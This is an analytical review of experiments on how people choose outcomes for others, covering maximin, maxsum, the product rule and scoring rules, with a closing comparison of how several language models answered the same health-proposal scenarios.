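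The opposite pattern is just as easy to defend. Early in an epidemic, when few people are immune, it can make sense to vaccinate the most vulnerable first and consider efficiency later. Echenique and colleagues give axioms for this kind of rule too. The most extreme example uses maximin until everybody is above some floor, and the average after that. If the floor is 3.5, drinks 2 and 3 both put everybody above it, and drink 3 wins because it has the higher average. If the floor is 4, A's utility of 4 from drink 3 is not above it, so drink 2 wins. Rules like this can be very sensitive to small errors. With this floor, raising A's utility from 4 to 4.01 would increase the score of drink 3 from 4 to about 7.5.

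Concern for the worst-off could rise or fall with prosperity, and the mathematics alone doesn't settle which. An experiment could look for either pattern by multiplying every number in a table by the same factor. Under maxsum, maximin, the product rule and the rest of the Atkinson family, people should choose the same option as before. If their choices shift in a consistent direction, none of those rules fully explains their choices.

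## Experiments on choosing one drink for two guests

Gates and colleagues ran three experiments on the hotel manager's problem. A total of 278 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, chose drinks for pairs of imaginary guests. Most chose as if they wanted the less happy guest to do as well as possible. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but the model makes people look more single-minded than their choices were.

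### The tables and the question

In Experiment 1, each participant saw 20 tables, one at a time, each with two guests and four coloured drinks. Participants were asked to imagine being a hotel manager whose guests had said how much they enjoyed each drink. The guests' names always started with A and B, such as Archie and Ben. Participants picked a drink and wrote down a reason. Each earned between $2.50 and $3.00.

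A program generated random tables and kept the ones that met several conditions. Both utilities for a drink had to be positive, and they had to add up to between 2 and 16 so that participants could do the sums in their heads. No table could contain the same pair of numbers twice, even in reverse order. No drink could be worse than another by all four of the rules under test, because hardly anyone would pick the worse one. Any two tables could share at most two drinks.

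Four of the 20 tables were like the manager's original one, where each drink is best by a different rule. In four others every drink had the same total utility, and in another four every drink had the same lowest utility. The remaining eight had no special structure. Gates and colleagues could not hold inequality constant in the same way without breaking their other conditions, because if two drinks are equally unequal, such as (2, 4) and (4, 8), one is better for both guests and the participant faces no trade-off.

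Each participant took part in one of five conditions. The basic condition had a human manager. In the second, a robot managed the hotel, and participants were asked which drink they would like the robot to serve. The third and fourth also had a robot manager, but the guests were described as friends in one and strangers in the other. In the fifth, the veil condition, the participant was one of the two guests but didn't know which.

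These variations could have mattered. People might expect a robot to be strictly impartial, or they might think a server needs to worry less about equality between friends, who can make it up to each other later.

### Four scores and four weights

The model has four scores for each drink. Three of them are the total, the lowest utility and the highest utility. The fourth, for inequality aversion, multiplies the two guests' shares of the total:

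$$F_{\text{IA}} = \frac{u_A}{u_A+u_B}\times\frac{u_B}{u_A+u_B}$$

This score is largest, at 1/4, when the guests do equally well. It measures relative inequality, so (2, 4) and (4, 8) get the same score, although the gap is twice as wide in the second.

Gates and colleagues then divided each score by the highest one in the same table. For the original four drinks, this gives:

| | Drink 1 (3, 4) | Drink 2 (5, 8) | Drink 3 (4, 11) | Drink 4 (12, 2) |
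|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Maxsum | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Maximin | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Inequality aversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The division puts the four rules on a common scale and shows how good a drink is compared with the others on offer. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that it also discards information about tables where a score is unusually high or low. For example, if the higher value is the best available, raising the lowest utility from 1 to 2 becomes a gain of 0.5, but raising it from 4 to 5 becomes a gain of only 0.2.

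The probability of choosing drink *j* depends on a weighted sum of these scores:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\sum_q \theta_q F_q(j)}}{\sum_k e^{\sum_q \theta_q F_q(k)}}, \qquad \theta_q \ge 0, \quad \sum_q \theta_q = 1$$

Here *q* stands for one of the four rules, *F<sub>q</sub>*(*j*) is its rescaled score for the drink, and θ<sub>q</sub> is the rule's weight. Gates and colleagues adapted the model from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to recover the goals behind somebody's behaviour so that a machine could imitate it. "Maximum entropy" means assuming as little as possible beyond what the observed behaviour requires. In a task with a single choice per table, the model reduces to the softmax rule with a weighted score.

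### Results for a single drink

The table below shows the percentage of people in each condition whose largest weight was on each rule. The last two columns show how often the model predicted a choice correctly, first using average weights from other participants on other tables, and then using each participant's own weights, fitted to the choices being predicted.

| Condition | People | Maximax | Maxsum | Maximin | Inequality aversion | Accuracy, others' weights | Accuracy, own weights |
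|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 8 | 3 | 83 | 6 | 72.9 | 75.4 |
| Robot | 35 | 14 | 17 | 63 | 6 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Robot, friends | 35 | 9 | 9 | 83 | 0 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Robot, strangers | 34 | 18 | 6 | 71 | 6 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Unknown guest (veil) | 33 | 27 | 18 | 48 | 6 | 59.5 | 78.2 |

Maximin was the most common rule in every condition, and in the basic condition it best described 30 of the 36 participants. The model's accuracy was far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing in every condition. With a human manager, a participant's own weights predicted their choices only slightly better than other people's weights did, so most people in that condition chose in much the same way.

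In a second analysis, which used no weights, Gates and colleagues added up the maximin scores of all the drinks people chose and compared the sum with the sums from 10,000 simulated experiments in which everybody chose at random. They did the same for the other three rules. In the basic condition, the real sum for maximin was 19.7 standard deviations above the random average. The figures were 11.2 for maxsum, 10.9 for inequality aversion and −0.2 for maximax. Because the rules overlap, the high figures for maxsum and inequality aversion don't show that people cared about them separately.

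Whether the manager was a human or a robot made no clear difference, but groups of 35 are too small to rule one out. Maximin best described 83 per cent of people when the manager was human and 63 per cent when it was a robot, and a gap that large could just about be chance (*p* is roughly 0.05). A study would need around 73 people per group to detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. There was no sign that people cared more about the total when the guests were friends.

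Gates and colleagues conclude that the preferred rule did not differ significantly across the five conditions (χ² = 6.67, *p* = 0.88). I don't think their test can support this, because it treats the summed scores as counts of people or choices, and these sums change very little even when behaviour changes a lot. Suppose all 35 people in one group always chose as in drink 2, while seven of the 35 in another group always chose as in drink 3. The test statistic comparing the two groups would be about 2.5, far below the 7.8 needed for significance. Comparing the number of people who chose as in drink 3, seven against none, gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

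By the same kind of count, maximin best described 16 of the 33 people in the veil condition, compared with 30 of 36 in the basic condition, a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.002). In the comparison with random choices, maxsum scored slightly higher than maximin (8.7 to 7.8), and inequality aversion fell to −0.1. Gates and colleagues discuss this shift in some detail, despite the result of their overall test.

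People also disagreed with one another more behind the veil. Each person's own weights predicted 78.2 per cent of their choices, while other participants' weights predicted only 59.5 per cent. Some of that gap arises because each person's own weights were fitted to the same choices they predicted. But own weights had the same advantage in the basic condition, where the gap was only 2.5 points, so most of the gap behind the veil probably reflects real differences between people.

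The written reasons are consistent with this, as participants behind the veil seemed to think less about fairness. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy", while another picked what seemed the safest drink. Gates and colleagues suggest that some participants treated the question as a gamble or a chance to be generous.

These results give little support to either Rawls or Harsanyi, though Rawls's argument concerned principles of justice for a whole society. People behind the veil followed maximin less often than outsiders did, and maxsum was the best description of only six of the 33. Nine seemed closer to maximax, which favors drink 4, even though that drink has a lower expected utility and a worse bad outcome than drink 3.

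### What happens without a precision parameter

Without a precision parameter, the weights have to reflect both which rule a person follows and how consistently that person chooses. Gates and colleagues don't discuss this problem. The calculations in this part check their formula independently.

Under the model, even a pure maximin chooser serves drink 2 only a third of the time. Raising that probability to 0.73, close to the accuracy in the basic condition, would require multiplying the scores by a precision of about 6.5.

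When the weighted scores differ this little, the logarithm of the probability of a choice is roughly

$$\log P(j) \approx -\log 4 + \sum_q \theta_q\left(F_q(j) - \bar F_q\right)$$

where the bar means the average over the four drinks. Each rule therefore contributes its weight times the chosen drink's advantage over the average drink. For drink 2 the advantages are 0.30 under maximin, 0.15 under inequality aversion, 0.05 under maxsum and −0.06 under maximax. Since the weights must add up to one, the fit improves whenever weight moves from a smaller advantage to a larger one. The best fit to somebody who serves drink 2 has all the weight on maximin.

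This would be harmless if that person cared only about the worse-off guest, but it also happens to people with mixed motives. Suppose a participant faces 20 tables like the original one and serves drink 2 at eight and drink 3 at the other twelve. If we fit a mixture of maximin and maxsum with a free precision parameter, the weights approach 0.4 on maximin and 0.6 on maxsum. The model without a precision parameter gives maximin a weight of exactly 1, even though this participant usually served the drink with the largest total.

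This happens because of the drinks that the participant never served. Maximin gives drink 4 a very low score, whereas maxsum scores it nearly as high as drink 3. The model cannot increase its precision to make drink 4 unlikely, so it puts all the weight on the rule that scores drink 4 lowest. In this example, the model classifies a participant who served drink 2 eight or more times as a pure maximin chooser, one who served it three or fewer times as a pure maxsum chooser, and one who served it four to seven times as a mixture.

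The real experiment used 20 different tables, so its thresholds will differ from these. But the 83 per cent in the basic condition may well include some people who compromised between maximin and maxsum.

The model has a smaller bias between maximin and inequality aversion. Both rules favor (5, 5) over (4, 8), but the rescaled scores are 1 and 0.8 under maximin, and 1 and 0.89 under inequality aversion. The probability of serving (5, 5) is therefore 0.55 under maximin and 0.53 under inequality aversion, so choosing (5, 5) counts as slightly better evidence for maximin. With a free precision parameter, both rules could fit this choice equally well.

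The main finding doesn't depend on any of this. The comparison with random choices uses no weights that could be pushed to an extreme, and it corrects for how widely each rule's scores vary. Maximin leads that comparison by a wide margin in all four conditions with an outside decider. The held-out accuracy is also unaffected, because it depends only on which drink the model ranks first. We can't tell from the study how much total utility people would give up for the worse-off guest.

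### Serving more than one drink

A manager who serves the same guests again can make up for an earlier disappointment. In Experiment 2, Gates and colleagues asked 24 people to serve two drinks from each table and another 21 to serve three. After their first choice, participants read that the guests had finished their drinks and that they, the participants, could serve another from the same table. Participants could see how many rounds there were and change their earlier answers.

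Someone who applies maximin separately to each round will serve drink 2 every time. Someone who applies it to the guests' totals can do better:

| Drinks served | A's total | B's total | Worse-off guest | Both guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 and 4 | 17 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 3 and 3 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 29 |

Serving drinks 3 and 4 once each leaves the worse-off guest with a total of 13, the highest for any of the ten possible pairs. A rates one of these drinks at 4 and B rates the other at 2, so each guest has one poor round and one excellent round. With three rounds, the best plan is to serve drinks 2, 3 and 4 once each, which gives both guests 21. Serving drink 2 three times would give them 15 and 24.

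To see whether people thought like this, Gates and colleagues analysed the choices twice. They first treated each round as a separate decision among four drinks, then treated all the rounds together as one decision among every possible combination of drinks. Ignoring order, there are 10 combinations for two rounds and 20 for three.

Maximin fits the combinations of rounds much better than the separate rounds. In the comparison with random choices, its figures were 19.2 for combinations of two rounds and 26.1 for three, against 5.4 to 11.9 for individual rounds. Combinations would have higher figures anyway, because they contain more data. Correcting for this by statistically combining the figures for separate rounds gives about 10 for two rounds and 14 for three, a little over half the figures for the combinations.

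| | Maximax | Maxsum | Maximin | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, first choice | 29 | 12 | 58 | 0 |
| Two rounds, second choice | 25 | 21 | 46 | 8 |
| Two rounds, totals | 0 | 12 | 87 | 0 |
| Three rounds, first choice | 14 | 10 | 62 | 14 |
| Three rounds, second choice | 19 | 29 | 38 | 14 |
| Three rounds, third choice | 29 | 5 | 48 | 19 |
| Three rounds, totals | 10 | 5 | 71 | 14 |

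In the two-round condition, maximin had the largest weight for 87 per cent of people when the model used the guests' totals over both rounds, but for only 58 per cent on the first choice and 46 per cent on the second. People who appeared to follow several different rules round by round were mostly helping the guest who was worse off over the whole evening.

The choices also changed from round to round. In the three-round condition, first choices did not differ significantly from those in the single-drink experiment on any of the 17 tables that could be compared. Second choices differed significantly on 15 of 20 tables, and third choices on 9 of 19. The individual tests are rough, because very few people gave some of the answers and Gates and colleagues did not correct for running so many tests. But chance alone would produce about one difference in 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the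 15 differences in second choices.

These changes don't prove that people were adding up totals. Some participants may have felt they should serve something different, a possibility Gates and colleagues raise. A person who applied maximin one round at a time would also still do reasonably well on totals, since serving drink 2 twice ties for the second-best pair.

Managers may instead be taking turns between the guests. A's favourite is drink 4 and B's is drink 3, so a manager who serves each guest's favourite once will choose the pair that maximises the lower total. Gates and colleagues report that the data did not support this strategy, but they give no figures. The low maximax scores for the totals don't rule it out, because taking turns keeps either guest from getting a very high total. The three-round condition would be a better test, because alternating favourites over three rounds gives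 one guest a second turn. On the original table, this produces totals of (28, 15) or (20, 24) instead of (21, 21).

An earlier study of television viewing suggests that giving everybody their favourite matters to people. In *Group modeling*, Masthoff asked people to choose a sequence of items for three viewers, using a table of the viewers' ratings. The participants cared about fairness and about avoiding misery for any one viewer. In a second experiment, participants judged how satisfied they would be with various sequences. They emphasised showing each viewer their top-rated item more than expected, even when it made another viewer miserable. They also gave special importance to the first and last items, whereas the analysis of drink totals treats drink 3 followed by drink 4 the same as drink 4 followed by drink 3.

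The running-total model was also weak at predicting exactly what people would serve, especially with three rounds:

| | Correct, held-out choices | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, each drink separately | 47.0 | 25 |
| Two rounds, whole combination | 39.3 | 10 |
| Three rounds, each drink separately | 45.8 | 25 |
| Three rounds, whole combination | 10.9 | 5 |

Predicting a whole combination is harder than predicting one drink, so we cannot compare the percentages directly. As a rough guide, if errors in different rounds were unrelated, a model that predicted 47 per cent of single drinks correctly would predict both drinks in a two-round combination about 22 per cent of the time. The running-total model did clearly better, at 39.3 per cent. For three rounds, the same calculation gives 9.6 per cent, only slightly below the model's 10.9 per cent. Running totals therefore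 help to explain people's choices over two rounds, but over three they are more useful for describing the general direction of those choices than for predicting them.

Even when it used each participant's own weights, the model predicted only 17.6 per cent of the three-drink combinations, so differences between people explain little of the failure. The difficulty of the arithmetic may explain more, because a participant would have to compare 20 pairs of totals to find the best set of three drinks, and none of those totals appeared on the screen.

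In Experiment 3, Gates and colleagues removed the arithmetic by presenting the totals from Experiment 2 as the utilities of single drinks, six to a table. They included the best combination under each rule in every table and filled the remaining places with the combinations people had chosen most often in Experiment 2. One group of 31 people saw totals from two rounds, and another of 29 saw totals from three.

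Maximin best described 90 per cent of people in the first group and 83 per cent in the second. Held-out accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the first group and 60.5 per cent for the second, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. People who can see the totals therefore choose predictably, which supports the idea that Experiment 2 was so hard to predict because there were many combinations and adding them up took effort.

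Gates and colleagues also treat Experiment 3 as evidence that people keep a running total. It supports this only indirectly, because its participants saw ordinary tables with one drink to choose and had nothing to keep track of. It does show that the preference for maximin holds with six options and larger numbers. The best evidence for running totals is still the two-round condition, which had 24 participants.

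### How far the result carries

The samples are too small to estimate precisely how common each rule is. Thirty people out of 36 is compatible with a true figure from about 68 to 92 per cent, even if the model classified everyone correctly. All the participants had American internet addresses. Gates and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk users are at least more varied than the economics students in some earlier experiments, and they would like to see whether economics students given the same tables would care more about the total.

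Having only two recipients is a more serious limit. When the manager serves drink 2 instead of drink 3, A gains one point and the other guest loses three. If a teacher made the same trade for a class of 30, one child would gain a point and the other 29 would lose three each, or 87 in total. Maximin recommends the trade equally in both cases. Gates and colleagues expect their finding to extend to three recipients but say they don't know whether it would hold for larger groups, where the numbers are harder to think about and people may fall back on other shortcuts. Yet they also suggest, with only thin support from an experiment with two guests, that a teacher following their participants' rule would find the child likely to have the worst time and choose the trip that this child would enjoy most.

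The trade-offs were also moderate. Choosing drink 2 over drink 3 requires a quasi-maximin weight of more than 2/3, but the weight could be 0.7 or 1. If drink 3 were worth (4, 40), B would lose 32 points by the same choice, which would require a weight above 0.97. Gates and colleagues chose tables where the decision was difficult, and they expect that everyone would take (4, 80) over (4, 4). They propose a further study that varies the size of the trade-off gradually to find where people change their minds. This would fill the largest gap in the results, since anyone using the model would need to know how much a point for the worse-off guest is worth.

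Every drink in the study benefited both guests. Choices between harms may work differently, because people often treat a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size. Gates and colleagues expect negative utilities to change what people do. The guests also had no needs and had done nothing to deserve better or worse drinks.

Participants gained or lost nothing by their choices, and no real guest received a drink. This suits most conditions, because the question is about a decider with no personal stake. It matters more in the veil condition, where a real payment to one of the two imagined guests would have given participants a reason to take the bad outcome seriously. Gates and colleagues left out payment to study disinterested judgments, but they accept that people with something to lose might have been more cautious. If so, the move away from maximin behind the veil could shrink or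 disappear.

The study compared only four rules, and Gates and colleagues don't claim that these cover everything people might reasonably want. The most important omission is the product rule, which ranks (4, 8) above (5, 5), as maxsum does, but ranks (5, 5) above (1, 12), as maximin does. Some people whom the model classed as following maxsum or maximin may have been closer to the product rule. The data are public, so a new analysis could add the product rule and a precision parameter without recruiting more participants.

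## Experiments on compromises between groups

The drink experiments did not test the product rule, and they involved only two guests, so there was never more than one person on each side of a trade-off. Moore and colleagues addressed both limitations with an experiment on health proposals that affect three groups. Their participants strongly preferred the product rule's choice to maxsum's. But most of the evidence comes from one kind of comparison, in which maximin and several other rules favor the same option as the product rule.

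### Three groups and three proposals

Participants read that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each would affect three groups of 33 people, called apple, bee and cow. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey, lower the cost of a visit or add years of life. Higher numbers were always better. Here is one of the scenarios about cost, with savings in dollars:

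| | Apple | Bee | Cow | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants had to say which proposal was "the best compromise". Maxsum picks proposal 2 and the product rule picks proposal 3.

Moore and colleagues generated their scenarios by computer. In the "focused" set every number was 1, 51 or 101, and in the "random" set the numbers could be anywhere from 1 to 101. From each set they sampled 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product disagreed and 16 in which the two agreed. They used the second kind to check that people understood the task.

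Nine numbers are a lot to compare, so some participants also saw charts. The area chart had one bar per group, with a coloured segment for each proposal, so that the total area of a colour matched the proposal's total. The volume chart drew each proposal as a box whose three sides were the three groups' outcomes, so that the volume matched the product. Participants saw the text with the area chart, the volume chart, both charts or neither, with 102 people in each condition. All were American users of Mechanical Turk who had answered all 13 questions correctly on a test of reading the charts. Only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the test did so, so the sample was unusually careful.

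In each condition, Moore and colleagues collected 216 responses to the focused scenarios where the rules disagreed. Guessing would give each proposal about 72.

| | Area chart | Volume chart | Both charts | No chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule's choice | 165 (76%) | 145 (67%) | 158 (73%) | 116 (54%) |
| Maxsum's choice | 26 (12%) | 38 (18%) | 24 (11%) | 37 (17%) |
| The remaining proposal | 25 (12%) | 33 (15%) | 34 (16%) | 63 (29%) |

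The product rule's proposal was by far the most popular in every condition. The maxsum proposal was about as popular as the one that neither rule selected, except when there was no chart, where it was less popular.

Choices were also noisiest in the condition without charts. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people chose it between 64 and 76 per cent of the time with charts, but only 42 per cent of the time without them. Many people without charts probably struggled with the numbers.

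Moore and colleagues find it striking that the area chart, which represents the total, did not lead people towards maxsum. But the chart may have encouraged maxsum only weakly, because the total is hard to judge by eye across three separate bars, while a group that gets only 1 has almost no colour in its bar. The volume chart result is more informative. This chart shows the product directly, yet people chose the proposal with the highest product slightly less often with it than with the area chart, so they were not simply picking the biggest box.

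### One comparison behind the counts

With only three possible numbers and groups of equal size, there are ten kinds of proposal, ignoring which group gets which number:

| Outcomes | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 51) | 53 | 51 |
| (1, 1, 101) | 103 | 101 |
| (1, 51, 51) | 103 | 2,601 |
| (1, 51, 101) | 153 | 5,151 |
| (51, 51, 51) | 153 | 132,651 |
| (1, 101, 101) | 203 | 10,201 |
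| (51, 51, 101) | 203 | 262,701 |
| (51, 101, 101) | 253 | 520,251 |
| (101, 101, 101) | 303 | 1,030,301 |

The product falls as the total rises only between (51, 51, 51) and (1, 101, 101), so these are the winners whenever the two rules have different clear winners in the focused set. The 216 responses are therefore answers to nearly the same question, with variations in the third proposal and the story.

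Many rules prefer (51, 51, 51). Maximin does because the worst-off group gets 51 instead of 1. Quasi-maximin does if the weight on the worst-off group is above 1/2, and the total minus gaps does if α is above 3/7. The Atkinson family does if ε is above about 0.47, which is less than halfway from maxsum (ε = 0) to the product rule (ε = 1). The counts are therefore good evidence against pure maxsum, but they don't favor the product rule over these other rules.

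Even a supporter of maxsum could choose (51, 51, 51), because the numbers in this experiment are dollars, days, minutes and years, and people may feel that saving 101 dollars is less than twice as good as saving 51. If the benefit of a saving grows with its square root, the total benefit is 21.4 for the equal proposal and 21.1 for the unequal one. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, so a dislike of unequal outcomes and a belief in diminishing returns predict the same choices here. The drink experiments avoided this problem by giving participants ratings of enjoyment.

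The wording of the task may also have made people's answers fit the product rule better. People who are asked for the best *compromise* may rule out a plan that gives one group next to nothing, even if they would recommend that plan when asked what the department should do. In the version of the task they gave to language models, Moore and colleagues also suggested that several parties might "have to accept a slightly worse outcome for themselves" to balance the group's desires. This fairly describes the move from (1, 101, 101) to (51, 51, 51), so if the human participants read the same sentence, it pointed them towards the equal proposal.

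### Where zero is

In that pair, the product rule's choice depends on how close the worst-off group is to zero. Adding 100 to every outcome turns (51, 51, 51) into (151, 151, 151), with a product of 3,442,951, and (1, 101, 101) into (101, 201, 201), with a product of 4,080,501. The product rule now chooses the second option, as maxsum does. Adding just 30 is enough to change its choice.

| Rule | Prefers (51, 51, 51) to (1, 101, 101) | Prefers (151, 151, 151) to (101, 201, 201) |
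|---|---|---|
| Maxsum | No | No |
| Product rule | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |
| Quasi-maximin | If λ is above 1/2 | If λ is above 1/2 |
| Total minus gaps | If α is above 3/7 | If α is above 3/7 |
| Atkinson | If ε is above about 0.47 | If ε is above about 2 |

Asking participants to choose between the proposals in the second pair would therefore be an easy and useful test. If most people still chose the equal proposal, the product rule's prediction would be wrong, and maximin or a mixture would describe their choices better. If they switched to the other proposal, maximin's prediction would be wrong.

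Anyone running such a test would have to specify where the extra 100 comes from, because Nash's version of the product rule counts only gains over the fallback. If every group saves 100 dollars whether or not the department adopts a proposal, the gains from agreement are still 51 each against 1, 101 and 101, and the equal proposal still has the higher product. The result changes only if the extra 100 is part of what the proposals offer. Moore and colleagues do not consider this baseline a significant assumption, because anyone who can assign values to the proposals can usually assign one to doing nothing. That may be true in practice, but the choice between these two proposals depends on where the baseline is set.

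The lowest outcome in these scenarios is 1, and a group that gets 1 gains almost nothing by accepting the proposal. So the finding may be that people won't call a proposal a compromise if a group gains almost nothing from it. That doesn't show how people trade one group's gains against another's when every group gets something worth having.

### Comparisons with inequality aversion and maximin

Moore and colleagues also compared the product rule with the total minus gaps, setting α at eleven values from 0 to 1. They used the focused scenarios and data from participants who had seen the area chart. Whenever the two rules selected different proposals, participants preferred the product rule's choice. At α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, however, the two rules selected the same proposal in every scenario. (These values are lower than 3/7 because this version of the total minus gaps averages over the groups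 instead of adding them up.) The comparison therefore rules out very weak and very strong inequality aversion, but the two accounts fit equally well at moderate levels. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying group sizes in future work.

In the same analysis, the rules disagree on 216 responses at α = 0, 96 at α = 0.1 and none at α = 0.2. This stepwise drop is puzzling because, if each rule had a clear winner in all 18 scenarios, every scenario would depend on the same pair and all the scenarios would switch at the same α. In some scenarios, options may instead have tied on the total, such as (101, 1, 1) and (1, 51, 51). A vote for the second of these fits the product rule but doesn't count against maxsum.

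Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product rule over maximin. In the focused set, though, the two rules never favor opposite proposals. Every proposal that gives all three groups at least 51 has a larger product than any proposal that gives some group 1. The rules differ only when proposals tie under maximin, such as (1, 101, 101) and (1, 51, 51). Someone who cared first about the worst-off group would also choose (1, 101, 101), because it is better for two groups and no worse for the third.

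Real conflicts between the two appear only in the random set, where the options might be (40, 40, 40) and (35, 60, 90). Maximin selects the first, which gives one group 5 more and the other groups 20 and 50 less. A preference for the second would be evidence against maximin, but the preregistered human study of the random scenarios used no charts, and answers to the focused scenarios were most erratic without charts.

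This conflicts only partly with the drink experiments, where maximin fitted best. The main result is consistent with maximin, since a maximin chooser would pick (51, 51, 51) every time. The conflict is in the random set comparison and the drinks table, where the product rule serves drink 3 and a maximin chooser serves drink 2. One possible explanation is the number of recipients, because protecting the worse-off of two guests disadvantages only one other person, while protecting the worst-off of three groups can disadvantage two. Another is that Gates and colleagues did not include the product rule among their candidates. A study that tested both rules on the same people, using the same question with two, three and more recipients, could distinguish between these explanations.

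A *floor* might also account for both results. Someone could first reject any option that leaves a recipient too badly off, then take the highest average among the rest. Masthoff studied this rule in her television experiments, where she called it "average without misery" and called maximin "least misery". Three invented items show the difference, if the floor excludes anything that a viewer rates below 4:

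| Ratings by three viewers | Average | Lowest | Product | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 2) | 7.0 | 2 | 180 | Plain average |
| (8, 7, 4) | 6.3 | 4 | 224 | Average without misery, product rule |
| (6, 5, 5) | 5.3 | 5 | 150 | Least misery |

Masthoff found that her participants used the plain average, the average without misery and least misery as strategies. In her second experiment, people judged that five of the strategies she tested would satisfy everybody in the group. They also didn't treat the steps on the rating scale as equal, so any model that adds or multiplies raw ratings may be inaccurate.

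With a floor anywhere from 2 to 51, the average without misery picks (51, 51, 51) over (1, 101, 101), as the product rule does. Both rules switch to the other option when everybody gets 100 more. People can apply the average without misery by checking the lowest number and roughly estimating the total, without multiplying, so it is a plausible description of what they do. However, a separate experiment would have to show that the floor stays fixed.

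Moore and colleagues regard their result as support for *contractualism*, the view that a choice is right if everyone affected would agree to it. They don't claim that people multiply in their heads. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers a contractualist theory of psychology, in which people approximate the ideal agreement using less mental effort. The theory fits the findings, because a group that gets almost nothing from a plan has little reason to agree to it. But the findings also fit the explanation that people are concerned for the worst-off group and don't think about agreement at all.

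People also favor compromise when moral values conflict, not just when groups do. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes dilemmas in which many participants thought it right to partly satisfy both values. Their judgments were consistent enough to pass the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, which tests whether one stable scale of value could have produced a set of choices. This consistency makes it reasonable to fit formulas to people's compromises, but many different formulas would pass the same test.

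### Compromise when people know only the rankings

Someone choosing for a group often knows how each member ranks the options but not how much each member values them. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, studied how third parties choose in this situation. Each participant saw how five other people ranked three options, then chose one option for all five. In some decisions, the options were ways of distributing five work tasks among the five people. In others, they were Swiss political parties, one of which would receive a contribution on the group's behalf. The participants knew that any of their decisions might affect a real group.

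In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet favoured the option that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote, while Jean-Charles de Borda proposed adding up the ranks that people give each option. Borda's method is a *scoring rule*, which gives an option points according to where each person ranks it. With three options, a scoring rule can give 1 point for first place, *s* points for second and 0 for last. Borda's rule has *s* = 0.5. At *s* = 0 only first places count, and at *s* = 1 the winner is the option that the fewest people rank last, a rule known as antiplurality.

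Two examples separate the rules:

| | Three people rank | Two people rank | Condorcet | Borda, *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A, B, C | B, C, A | A | B | B |
| Case 2 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A | A | B |

In case 2, everybody ranks B second. A gets 3 points and B gets 5*s*, so B wins if *s* is above 0.6. A majority prefers A, but two people rank it last.

Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each participant to the rule whose implied choices across such cases were closest to the participant's own. The overwhelming majority chose as if they were using a scoring rule. The two most common rules were Borda's and one close to antiplurality, and very few participants followed the majority. More than 60 per cent fitted a rule with *s* above 0.5, which gives more weight to moving somebody from their last choice to their second than from their second to their first.

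The classification could have missed rules that it did not include, so Ambuehl and Bernheim also grouped participants by their choices alone. They found only one additional rule that more than 2 per cent of people used, and it differed from the near-antiplurality rule in just one of 17 cases. The rules also predicted choices that had not been used to match participants to rules. This held even between the two domains, work tasks and political parties, although the mix of rules differed slightly between them. Further experiments with the general public in Sweden and the United States used charities as the options and found much the same mix as among the students in the main experiment.

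These results make it less likely that the preference for compromise comes from the particular numbers Moore and colleagues used, because these experiments had no outcomes of 1 and the decisions could have real consequences. People may still treat last place as a kind of floor. Unlike maximin, antiplurality counts how many people are at the bottom, so one person in last place is better than two.

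Participants also used the rankings to infer how strongly people felt. Suppose a participant chooses B in case 1, and C then becomes unavailable. Participants tended to keep their original choice if the rankings still showed the unavailable option, but often changed it if that option was removed from the rankings too. Without C, the rankings show only that three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. With C included, the two appear to dislike A strongly, since they rank it below an option that the other three put last. Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that people use guesses about utility alongside the ranks. Fitting a utility model to such choices would require knowing those guesses.

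### Language models given the same proposals

Moore and colleagues put their scenarios to five language models as well. The models could not see charts, so the prompts described in words how to calculate the total, the product, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of focused scenarios in which people and models made the recommended choice:

| | Area | Volume | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
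| *Sum and product disagree: chose the product's option* | | | | |
| People | 76 | 67 | 73 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 93 | 90 | 88 |
| Claude 3 | 86 | 94 | 92 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 67 | 60 | 74 |
| *Sum and product agree: chose their shared option* | | | | |
| People | 73 | 64 | 76 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| Claude 3 | 48 | 70 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 58 | 43 | 30 |

When the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 never chose the option picked by maxsum, even when the prompt explained how to calculate the total. Claude 2.1 behaved much like Claude 3 in these cases. The weakest model, davinci-002, performed at about chance throughout.

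When the rules agreed, the better models did surprisingly badly. GPT-4 usually answered correctly when asked which proposal had the largest "area" or "volume", so the problem was not arithmetic. Moore and colleagues infer that something other than the sum or the product determined which proposals the models chose as compromises. One possibility is evenness for its own sake, which would favour (1, 1, 1) over (51, 101, 101).

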